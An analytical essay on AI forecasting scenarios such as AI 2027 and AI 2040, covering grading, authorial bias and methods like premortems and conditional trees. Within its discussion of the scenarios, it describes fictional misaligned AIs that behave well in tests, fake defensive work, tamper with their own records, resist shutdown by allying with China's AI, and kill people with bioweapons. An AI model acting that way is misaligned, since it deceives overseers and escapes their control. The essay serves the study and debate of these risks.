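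In February, uplift was the scenario's worst category. Nine months later, a closely related measure was ahead of the scenario. One new report can completely change a grade based on a quantity this uncertain, and this one had serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4, reality's five-month lead over the scenario would shrink and might disappear.

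Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move sooner, but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. The new dates also leave the dispute with titotal unsettled, because superhuman coders could arrive in 2027, as in the scenario, even if the original model's curve was badly justified.

### Other forecasters

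An error of 10–30% in speed could be good or bad, depending on how accurate other forecasts were. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts made since late 2024 with events up to October 2026, including some by superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
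| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

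Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

That last verdict uses the authors' own figure of 70–90%, so it isn't an independent check on their grading. The comparison also mixes different kinds of forecast. The superforecasters gave medians, while *AI 2027* was set in the year its authors considered most likely. One of them, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. A fast scenario will look good in a period when AI progresses faster than most people expected. If progress had stalled in 2025, *AI 2027* would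 have been among the worst entries on Todd's list, and the superforecasters might have looked accurate.

The items on such a list aren't independent tests either. The same improvement in AI raises mathematics scores, lengthens time horizons and increases revenue, so a forecaster who is right about the overall speed of progress will be right about many items.

Respondents to a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025, when the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure. *AI 2027* overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue too, so its errors were partly the common errors of people who follow AI closely. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected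 no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### Why the early years say little about the later ones

Most of the items graded so far are benchmark scores, revenues, valuations and amounts of computing power. These are the easiest claims to check, and among the easiest to predict, because each had a trend to extrapolate. In *sorenj's Shortform*, sorenj found that METR's time horizons were still close to those predicted in *AI 2027*, but added that this part of the scenario was easy to predict, as its authors acknowledge. The scenario's claims about unintended goals and an AI takeover concern later years.

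A scenario's correct early claims support its later ones only if people who reject the later claims expected something different by now, and many of them did not. Someone can expect AI to write most software by 2026 and still think that its developers will keep control of it. Suppose a reader thinks AI has a 20% chance of taking over, and that the events of 2025 and 2026 had a 60% chance of matching *AI 2027* if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. After seeing the match, the reader should raise the 20% only to about 23%.

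The early record is more informative about speed. Readers who were sure AI progress would stall by 2026 were wrong, and should now take the scenario's dates more seriously. The November report is also better evidence about takeoff than any benchmark score, because it concerns AI's contribution to AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario. But the report describes an early stage of that process, and people who accept its findings still disagree about how far the process will go.

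The claims about alignment are the hardest to grade. In *AI 2027*, the models of late 2025 flatter researchers and, in contrived tests, sometimes hide evidence of failure, and nobody has the tools to tell whether they would stay honest in other situations. A reader of the scenario's grading pointed out that nobody can measure alignment the way they can measure performance on SWE-bench. The scenario's misaligned AIs behave well for as long as they need to, so a year without a serious incident would be consistent with either aligned or misaligned models.

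Graders can state in advance what evidence would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level general AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall far behind. The essay's argument about competition between countries relies on this prediction, and averaging it with the successes would have hidden that it failed.

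## How can a scenario be biased towards its authors' priorities?

A scenario can have plausible steps and fairly accurate dates and still favour the conclusion its authors wanted. Several continuations are usually plausible at each step. If the authors keep choosing the one that suits their conclusion, a reader who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing wrong, and the authors may not notice the pattern themselves.

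A scenario is biased when a choice in it helps the authors' case and readers have reason to mistake that choice for part of the forecast. This doesn't apply to open advocacy such as *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls a wish list. Readers therefore know why the American president in the story makes only good decisions.

### Six choices that can tilt a story

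A scenario's authors choose its *default path*, meaning what happens if nobody adopts their proposal. The worse that path is, the better the proposal looks. According to Alexander, *AI 2040* begins on course for an intelligence explosion that either ends the world or leaves it under a permanent oligarchy. Compared with that, even a plan with a 15% chance of total catastrophe is attractive. Critics can likewise make a proposal look worse by assuming a better default path. Ramez Naam called the proposal, Plan A, a recipe for authoritarianism. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Naam was comparing it with a world where AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong.

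Authors also decide which actors react to events. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the American government never simply takes over the AI companies, even though politicians in the story think the companies are too powerful. A takeover would make it hard to preserve Plan A's dozens of competing private companies.

A scenario can favor one plan by giving it more luck or more detail than the others. Plan A needs voters and politicians to support a long series of sensible policies, and in the story they do so partly because trustworthy AI forecasters advise them. Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy". One of the scenario's authors told a reader of the AI Futures Project's post that he had put less detail into the rival plans and ended them without a definite outcome.

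The choice of end point can also bias a scenario. Citrini's story of mass unemployment stops in June 2028, with protesters camping outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the memo had been dated 2031, it would have had to cover whether people found other work and what the government did.

Authors can leave out harms, including those of their own proposal. Alexander points out that delaying AI also delays any help it could give against dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks a delay of decades would still be acceptable, but the main text of *AI 2040* does not include the argument.

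Finally, many people learn only a scenario's title and date, so they miss any caveats about its timing. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives soon after people hand final control to AIs in 2040. Alexander says this is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them until 2100.

These choices don't all support the same conclusion. Some critics think *AI 2027* makes humanity too helpless, while a commenter on *AGI probably not 2027* thought the scenario gave the American executive branch implausible foresight. To find a bias, a reader has to work out which conclusion each choice supports.

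### Richard Ngo on *AI 2040*

Richard Ngo worked part-time for the AI Futures Project for about a year, mostly criticising *AI 2040* and suggesting improvements. The group acted on some of his suggestions, then paid him to write up his remaining objections, which he published alongside the scenario in July 2026 as *Selective Optimism*. Ngo warned readers not to treat him as unbiased, because he had been paid, and said the group had not reviewed the essay. His objections concern the whole framing of the scenario, so the payment doesn't seem to have made him go easy on the group.

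Ngo calls *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast". The authors leave out both futures they consider implausible and futures they consider bad, so readers can't tell why a particular future is missing. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the AIs take over in 2040. Ngo thinks this is much too fast for most people to understand what is happening and consent to it. Readers can't tell from the story whether the authors agree but believe that nothing slower is feasible, or whether they think the speed is fine.

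He also argues that people writing an optimistic forecast make a political choice when they decide how optimistic to be. Suppose some authors think longer slowdowns are better, and give a five-year slowdown a 20% chance, a ten-year one 10%, and a thirty-year one 2%. If they write only about outcomes with at least a 10% chance, they will publish the ten-year story. If they accept anything above 1%, they will publish the thirty-year story. Their beliefs are the same in both cases, but readers will get different ideas of what to hope for.

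Ngo is worried because *AI 2040* describes its slowdown as "five centuries in five years" of progress. He doubts that anyone wants change that fast, including people who want AI to accelerate. If well-known advocates of caution present that pace as their hope, anyone who asks for something slower may look unrealistic.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* partly accepts the criticism. The authors wish they had separated description from recommendation better, but say the difficulty is inherent in the format. They wrote a supplement on the plan's assumptions to help with this, and Larsen referred to a supplement of this kind in his reply to Ngo. Mowshowitz argues that any story has to follow one path, and that giving up stories would be far worse. He adds that both he and the authors would prefer a slower handover. But this supports Ngo's point, since readers of the main story could easily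 have assumed that the authors wanted the handover they described.

Krier had made a broader accusation, that it is easy to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The authors replied that it is very difficult, because ideas they liked often turned out to be inconsistent with other parts of the plan. Requiring consistency rules out some stories, but it can't remove the bias, because many consistent stories remain. *AI 2027*, for example, has two opposite endings that follow from nearly the same beginning.

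Ngo had also advised the group to remove every date after the deal, since the pace would depend on unpredictable things like alignment research and elections. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have mocked the scenario for having no dates. He is probably right about the critics, but some dates are more useful than others. Engineers can use the year when verification technology has to be ready to work out when to start, while nobody has to prepare differently for a handover in 2040 than for one in 2050.

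#### Treating the race with China as given

*AI 2040* is organised around stopping a race between the United States and China. Ngo expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders become cautious anyway. Republicans fear that technology companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of the companies' owners, and the Chinese leadership fears losing control of the population. He notes that domestic conflicts kept the United States from competing much harder with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

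Ngo thinks treating the race as the default can make it more likely. He compares this with the mathematician John von Neumann's support for a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Von Neumann reasoned abstractly and left out many of the practical frictions that kept the two countries from war. Ngo would rather begin with domestic regulation, which *AI 2040* covers only as an aside.

According to Mowshowitz, Larsen answers that people already think and talk in terms of a race, especially in Washington. Mowshowitz has always disliked the race framing, but he thinks most people would dismiss a scenario that ignored the distrust between the United States and China. He also quotes a critic who thinks the scenario takes American hostility to China too lightly, and he sees such opposite complaints as a sign that the authors are doing something right. That is weak evidence, because almost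 any position has critics on both sides. The distrust is a good reason to include a race in the story, but it doesn't show that an international deal has to come before domestic rules. Within weeks of publication, Kokotajlo favoured starting with domestic rules.

#### Treating a fast takeoff as given

Ngo also thinks the authors accept a sharp takeoff too uncritically. He argues that if people twenty years ago had seen today's benchmark scores, they would have expected AI to have transformed the world by now, yet its effects outside the AI industry have been modest. He expects the industry to accumulate power gradually, and thinks that in 10 to 20 years controlling AI might matter about as much as controlling the American or Chinese military does today.

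Kokotajlo rejected the word "uncritically" and pointed to his forecasting record. He also considers the use of AI to speed up AI research a real-world effect, probably the most important one.

Other critics doubt the economics. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument weak even if the technological one is right, which makes him wonder about the policies that depend on it. Mowshowitz thinks slower growth would hardly change the recommendations. He is probably right about the main one, slowing down, because the case for it depends on how capable AI becomes and doesn't require the economy to grow by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, as it does in the story. But that growth pays for the generous dividend that supports people who have lost their jobs. With less money to distribute, the government might struggle to keep public support for the plan.

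### Vitalik Buterin on *AI 2027*

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030 by releasing biological weapons that spread unnoticed and then triggering them with a chemical spray. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet *AI 2027* also expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks a civilisation that can do that should also be able to protect itself better against disease.

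He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, tests that tell people immediately when to quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8, and a disease dies out when each case infects fewer than one new person on average.

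Consensus-1 could get around these defences if it controlled the people running them, hacked the equipment, or persuaded everyone that defence was unnecessary. Buterin thinks all three can be made much harder. Software developers can fix bugs before release if their AI finds them as well as the attacker's does. And if millions of superintelligent AIs can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he suggests, superintelligence may be less powerful than the scenario assumes. To protect people from persuasion, he wants them to have personal AIs that are loyal to them, starting with officials and other important decision-makers.

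Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The defences would have to come from the same AIs that were planning the takeover. Those AIs could fund defensive projects for show and leave out the ones that would work. Tom Davidson suggested that human experts draw up their own list of the fifty best projects and become suspicious if the AI has missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that this would persuade enough people. He said that outside experts could already list reforms that OpenAI ought to make but hasn't, and most people don't conclude that the company is evil.

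Kokotajlo also conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the story, which the authors kept simple partly to save words. He agreed with Buterin that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned should not be the only plan.

The authors' explanation for the weak defences assumes that no powerful AI in the story is trustworthy. This assumption also favours their emphasis on aligning the leading AI. A reader can reverse the assumption to see how much of the ending depends on it.

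### An audit of the race ending

Suppose that in early 2028 a second American company is three months behind OpenBrain and has an AI that reliably does what the company wants. The rest of the scenario stays the same, so OpenBrain's AI is still misaligned, and OpenBrain and the government still trust it.

The second company now has to convince people that its AI is the trustworthy one, which is difficult because OpenBrain's AI also behaves well in tests and is slightly better at everything. Eli Lifland, commenting on the same post, thought the important question for 2028 might be whether people can evaluate alignment at all. If they can't, the government will probably keep buying from OpenBrain.

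The company also has to stay independent. OpenBrain could undercut its prices or persuade the government to merge the two companies, as the government does with the leading companies in the slowdown ending. If either happens, the trustworthy AI disappears and the original story resumes.

If the company survives, it has more than two years to prepare for the attack in mid-2030. Davidson argues that even a six-month lag would be fine, since building the physical infrastructure for a takeover takes years. Kokotajlo thinks six months would probably be too much. A short lag could matter because Agent-4 speeds up research fiftyfold in the scenario, so three months equals 12.5 years of research at the old pace. The defenders could install every planned filter and sensor and still face a weapon that their AI had not predicted.

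The new weapon might cause no symptoms, and ordinary tests, which are designed for known pathogens, might miss it. Nobody would then know to quarantine, and Buterin's reduction in transmission would fall from 18-fold to 6-fold. Each person with a disease as contagious as measles would still infect 2.5 others on average. The defence therefore depends on sensors that can detect a pathogen nobody has seen before.

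If the sensors work, the AI has to expect that an attack might partly fail, which Buterin thinks could deter it. The AI might also wait, choose another weapon or start a war it expects to win. Almost everyone could still die, but not through the steps in the original story.

The reversal also changes the policy advice. In the original ending, no company has a trustworthy AI, so merging the companies would do little harm and might slow the race. In the revised story, a merger could destroy the only AI able to build reliable defences. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion and sees it as a reason to oppose a single national AI project.

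Kokotajlo thinks the new starting point is unlikely, because the work needed to align an AI would probably put a company more than three months behind. Whether the delay would be that long is a good question for research, and a much narrower one than whether *AI 2027* is biased towards doom.

### Scenarios with other priorities

The same tests apply to optimists. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes how AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He says openly that he is concentrating on what could go right, so the essay assumes by default that people have mostly managed the risks. If alignment took ten years longer than the rest of the technology, people would have to choose between waiting for the cures and getting them from AI that nobody can trust. An essay about the benefits gives little help with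 that choice. Amodei's company also sells AI, and he acknowledges in the essay that such writing can look like propaganda.

Forecasts of slow change can also have a convenient default. In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will then be able to do things that such forecasts rule out.

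Reversing this assumption changes part of the slow forecast. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt AI, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a fast takeoff inside the company, though it might delay the effects on everyone else. A reader who works on deploying AI told Mowshowitz that liability, procurement and office habits remain serious obstacles, and that more capable models have so far needed more people to deploy them.

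Buterin returned to this dispute in a 2026 comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He observed that critics call Plan A naive about human cooperation but don't think it's naive to assume that superintelligence will go well by default. In his view, their position makes sense if AI is a normal technology, but not if superintelligence is almost certain by 2040. He doesn't know which is true.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* urges the United States to stay ahead of China. *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (Häggström, 2024) finds the essay too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others, and Häggström thinks this combination could harm cooperation. Aschenbrenner later started an AI-focused hedge fund with the same name. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack* describes the fund's sharp losses on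 concentrated bets made partly with borrowed money. Someone who risks money on a prediction probably believes it, but also gains if other investors come to believe it.

Citrini's scenario relies on an economy that can't adapt. Alap Shah, its co-author, describes layoffs that reduce spending and so cause more layoffs, "with no natural brake". Suppose AI directly eliminates 100,000 jobs, and each lost job reduces spending enough to eliminate another 0.9 jobs. The total is 100,000 / (1 − 0.9), or a million. If unemployment benefits keep people spending, so that each lost job eliminates only 0.6 more, the total is 250,000. The losses grow without limit only if each lost job eliminates at least one more. In *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (Reuters, 2026), the fund manager Nick Ferres said he took the report "seriously, not literally", and agreed with critics that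 it underplayed the economy's ability to adapt.

An investment firm could profit from a scenario that lowers the price of shares it has bet against. According to Oninvest, Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said the firm had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, three of the companies named in its scenario. He said it held shares in companies likely to gain from AI, including Nvidia and Alphabet. If his account is accurate, the firm had little to gain from a crash.

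### Can a scenario bring about what it describes?

The S&P 500 fell by more than 1% on Monday, February 23, 2026, the day after Citrini's memo appeared. *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first such dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

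The Guardian article *A feedback loop with no brake* attributes some of the fall to new American tariffs, and Reuters reported that an index of American software shares was already down 24% for the year. The best evidence for the memo's influence is that shares in companies it named fell much further than the market. CNN's figures, quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026), show American Express down 7.2%, DoorDash down 6.6% and the private equity firm KKR down 8.89%.

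The memo therefore very probably helped cause a small part of what it describes, a fall in share prices. Nobody has shown that it caused any of the layoffs it describes. Lower share prices might push companies to replace staff with AI sooner, but that is conjecture. Investors sold even though the preface, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

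#### *AI 2027* in Washington

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read *AI 2027*. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

His answer can't show that *AI 2027* made him think about AI as a race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, AI companies had promoted that idea for years. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the "AI War". *AI 2027* came out more than two months later. In *AI 2027*, the race also kills almost everyone, so a reader could finish it wanting a treaty, better security at AI companies, or a faster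 American programme. The scenario had influential readers, but we don't know whether it changed any decision.

Ngo's worry about a self-fulfilling race is still worth taking seriously, and a simple model shows when it would apply. The model uses invented numbers for the value of each outcome to a country.

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
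| It races | 7 | 4 |

Let *p* be the country's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so the country does better by holding back if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. A government that starts at 60% will hold back. If a persuasive scenario lowers its estimate to 50%, the government will race. The other government may then race in response, which will make the authors appear to have been right.

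But if racing while the other side holds back is worth 12 instead of 7, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, and no scenario about the race can make it more likely. The danger of a self-fulfilling scenario therefore depends on whether governments would prefer mutual restraint to winning. Ngo thinks fear of disruption at home gives them good reason to prefer mutual restraint.

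Scenarios can also prevent what they describe. If *AI 2027* led American companies to improve their security, and this stopped China from stealing a leading model, graders would still have to mark the predicted theft as wrong.

### What open advocacy does and doesn't excuse

Advocates may choose favourable assumptions as long as readers can see that they have done so. *AI 2040* can therefore assume that America adopts Plan A. But if its authors made China's response, economic growth or alignment research turn out well in order to make the plan attractive, the scenario would be biased, even though it openly advocates the plan. *AI 2027* has less room for favourable assumptions because its authors offer it as a prediction.

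Some omissions are harder to classify. Alexander says the group moved its account of how people might divide up the galaxies out of the main text because it feared policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. The group didn't hide the material, which is still in the epilogue and a supplement, but a policymaker who reads only the main story will think the authors expect a more ordinary future than they do. One of the authors also told a reader of the AI Futures Project's post that he had been reluctant to discuss enhancing human intelligence, partly because the topic would provoke hostility and partly because he thought it less important than the reader did. That was an ordinary editorial decision if importance was his main reason, but if he mainly wanted to avoid hostility, he left out an option that some supporters of a long halt consider essential, and readers of the scenario had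 no way to know.

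## How can opponents and rival scenarios make the test fairer?

In *adversarial scenario design*, someone who doubts a forecast describes the plausible future that would count most strongly against it. This gives readers who suspect bias in the original scenario an alternative to guessing what it left out. Both sides also write down beforehand what they would believe if each future came about.

A scenario in which a forecast fails tests the reasoning behind the forecast. It doesn't refute the forecast as a counterexample refutes a universal claim, because a forecaster who gives an outcome a 70% chance already accepts that it may not happen. Suppose a forecaster expects superintelligence by 2035 because AI will automate AI research. A doubter could write a story in which a war destroys the main chip factories in 2028, but the forecaster could fairly answer that the reasoning was sound and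 the war was bad luck. A story would challenge the reasoning more directly if AI did nearly all the research at the leading companies by 2028 but progress didn't speed up, because there weren't enough chips to run the experiments.

The forecaster can do the same to a doubter who expects slow adoption to keep AI's effects gradual, by writing a scenario in which adoption is slow but one company still builds superintelligence. A paid critic such as Ngo can point out that a scenario ignores futures like these, and opposing players may reach one by chance during a game, but a rival author has to work one out from beginning to end.

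### Imagining that the forecast has failed

Even before they have an opponent, forecasters can look for futures that would prove them wrong. In a *premortem*, devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a leader presents a plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each team member writes down possible reasons, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, and the project manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan. For a forecast, the announcement might be that it is 2035 and AI still can't do research without people.

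Popular accounts exaggerate the evidence for this. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein cites a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington as showing that people become 30% better at finding the correct reasons for an outcome when they imagine it has already happened. But according to *The premortem*, a review of the research, the study found only that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that the event had certainly happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

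*The premortem* also describes a 2016 experiment that did assess quality. Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel judged that teams using premortems found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at finding the hard-to-predict risks that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the technique, reports that teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used premortems, without taking longer to plan.

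Premortems also lower people's confidence. In an experiment with 178 students, imagining that a pandemic plan had failed reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. This helps overconfident people, but it could make an overcautious forecast worse. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so people who expect slow progress should do a premortem too.

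In a series of studies with 2,345 participants, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021, *Problems with Premortems*) found that people who imagined failing at something tended to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were also no more likely than others to do anything to improve their results. A forecaster might likewise list wars and recessions but never consider a mistake in the forecast's reasoning. One remedy is to ask for a second list, of reasons the forecast failed even though every outside event went as expected.

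Planners can use the same change of perspective with whole scenarios. In *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, Rollier and Turner (1992) gave 64 professional planners business scenarios written either as possible futures or as events that had already happened. The planners had more ideas with the second kind, and judges rated their plans higher overall. This supports using memos from the future like Citrini's, at least as prompts for planning. The experiment did not test whether such scenarios make forecasts more accurate, and a story told as history may seem more probable than it is.

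### Rival scenarios and prizes

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to debate and counter *AI 2027*, and announced plans to give thousands of dollars in prizes to the best alternative scenarios. Prizes help because a detailed scenario takes months to write, and critics rarely have anyone to pay them for it. But if the original team also judges the entries, it may prefer scenarios that share most of its premises. Including a judge who disagrees with the original scenario would reduce this problem.

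One rival branch, written with help from the AI Futures Project, appeared in early 2026. Its two main changes are that OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind and that OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down. Agent-4 expects to be caught, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. Meanwhile, the American government has Agent-4 and a competitor's AI test each other's alignment, but the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records. This is one possible answer to Lifland's question about whether people in 2028 could evaluate alignment at all.

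The branch keeps the original's dates, because changing too much at once would make it hard to see what caused the differences. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the government more competent and the AIs more persuasive. Five yes-or-no changes can be combined in 32 ways. A reader who compares the branch with *AI 2027* sees only two of those combinations, and can't tell which change mattered most. Adding the changes one at a time and summarising the result of each would help.

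The branch also keeps the fast takeoff, so it is of little use to anyone who doubts that assumption. Larsen would like a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive. It would include versions of Plan A that change any of its listed assumptions, and stories about worse plans that would be easier to carry out. The set would be more informative if some of the writers rejected the group's main premises.

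### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Two authors can write rival scenarios and learn nothing from them for years. To prevent this, they can ask what they would believe if a scenario came true up to a given stage. At a 2024 workshop that Lifland helped run, participants asked what their median date for superintelligence would be if a colleague's scenario had come true that far. They asked similar questions about the chance of a good future and of humanity losing control.

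The answers in this example are invented. Each row adds an event to the ones above it.

| What has happened so far | Forecaster's chance of superintelligence by 2035 | Doubter's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 70% | 10% |
| AI completes month-long research projects alone | 80% | 14% |
| AI progress becomes three times as fast | 92% | 55% |
| Progress returns to its old speed after a year | 45% | 12% |

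Whether AI completes the research projects would hardly change either person's view, so they can stop arguing about it. The doubter would take a lasting acceleration in progress very seriously, and the forecaster would lose confidence if the acceleration faded. Both should therefore look for early signs of whether automated research speeds up progress, and for how long.

The answers also have to be consistent. Suppose the forecaster thinks the research projects have an 80% chance of happening. If seeing them happen would raise the forecast from 70% to 80%, seeing them not happen would have to lower it to 30%, because 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. A forecaster is being inconsistent if they would become more confident when the event happened but no less confident when it didn't.

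METR (2025) asked eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters questions of this kind. It defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 with as much growth in *effective compute* as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

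The experts gave this acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so observing this would remove most of the disagreement. Success on a benchmark of day-long tasks would be much less informative, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

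However, they still disagreed about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about extreme events such as global energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that human-level general AI had arrived, while superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, but they suggest that better measurements of AI research would settle only part of the dispute.

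### Attaching questions to scenarios

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a more systematic way to connect scenarios with probabilities. Planners first write several different scenarios. For each one, they identify early signs that the world is heading that way and turn those signs into a cluster of questions with dates and clear answers. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each answer and update their estimates as news arrives. A cluster of answers can give better evidence about which future is coming than a single answer, which reveals little on its own.

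Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance and gradual progress a 70% chance. One question is whether AI will be running most experiments at a leading company by the end of next year. The reader thinks this is 60% likely if a fast takeoff is coming and 20% likely if progress will be gradual.

- Fast takeoff and a yes: 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18
- Gradual progress and a yes: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14

If the answer is yes, the probability of a fast takeoff rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. If the answer is no, it falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 18%.

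A second yes, with the same probabilities, would raise the 56% to 79% if the two answers are independent within each scenario. But if the second question is about another company that uses the same AI, a yes may barely raise the probability. Forecasters who treat closely related questions as independent will become far too confident.

Someone who started with a 5% chance of a fast takeoff, and agreed with the reader about what the indicator means, would move to about 14%. The gap between them would grow from 25 percentage points to more than 40, even though both responded correctly by tripling their odds. People can therefore agree completely about what the evidence means and still end up further apart.

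As with any set of scenarios, the reader should also reserve some probability for futures that neither author wrote.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, combined scenarios and forecasts in a similar way. They described four possible states of the world in 2030, then used the judgement of subject experts and professional forecasters to look for the actions most likely to lead to a good outcome.

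### Which questions are worth asking?

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to find questions whose answers would change people's minds. They worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would help reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then named events that would greatly change the estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event had happened. A chain of these events, with branches for whether or not each one happens, forms a *conditional tree*.

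The researchers turned the events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the answers and how each answer would change their view of extinction. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which depends on how much an answer would change someone's view and how likely that answer is.

For example, suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance. A dramatic event with a 0.5% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 50%, but its absence would lower it only to 9.8%, for an average change of 0.4 percentage points. A duller event with a 40% chance would raise the estimate to 16%, and its absence would lower it to 6%, for an average change of 4.8 points. By this simple measure, asking about the duller event is twelve times as informative.

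McCaslin and colleagues took the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms and compared them with 13 of their own questions. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions about 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test had only 0.27% of the maximum possible value.

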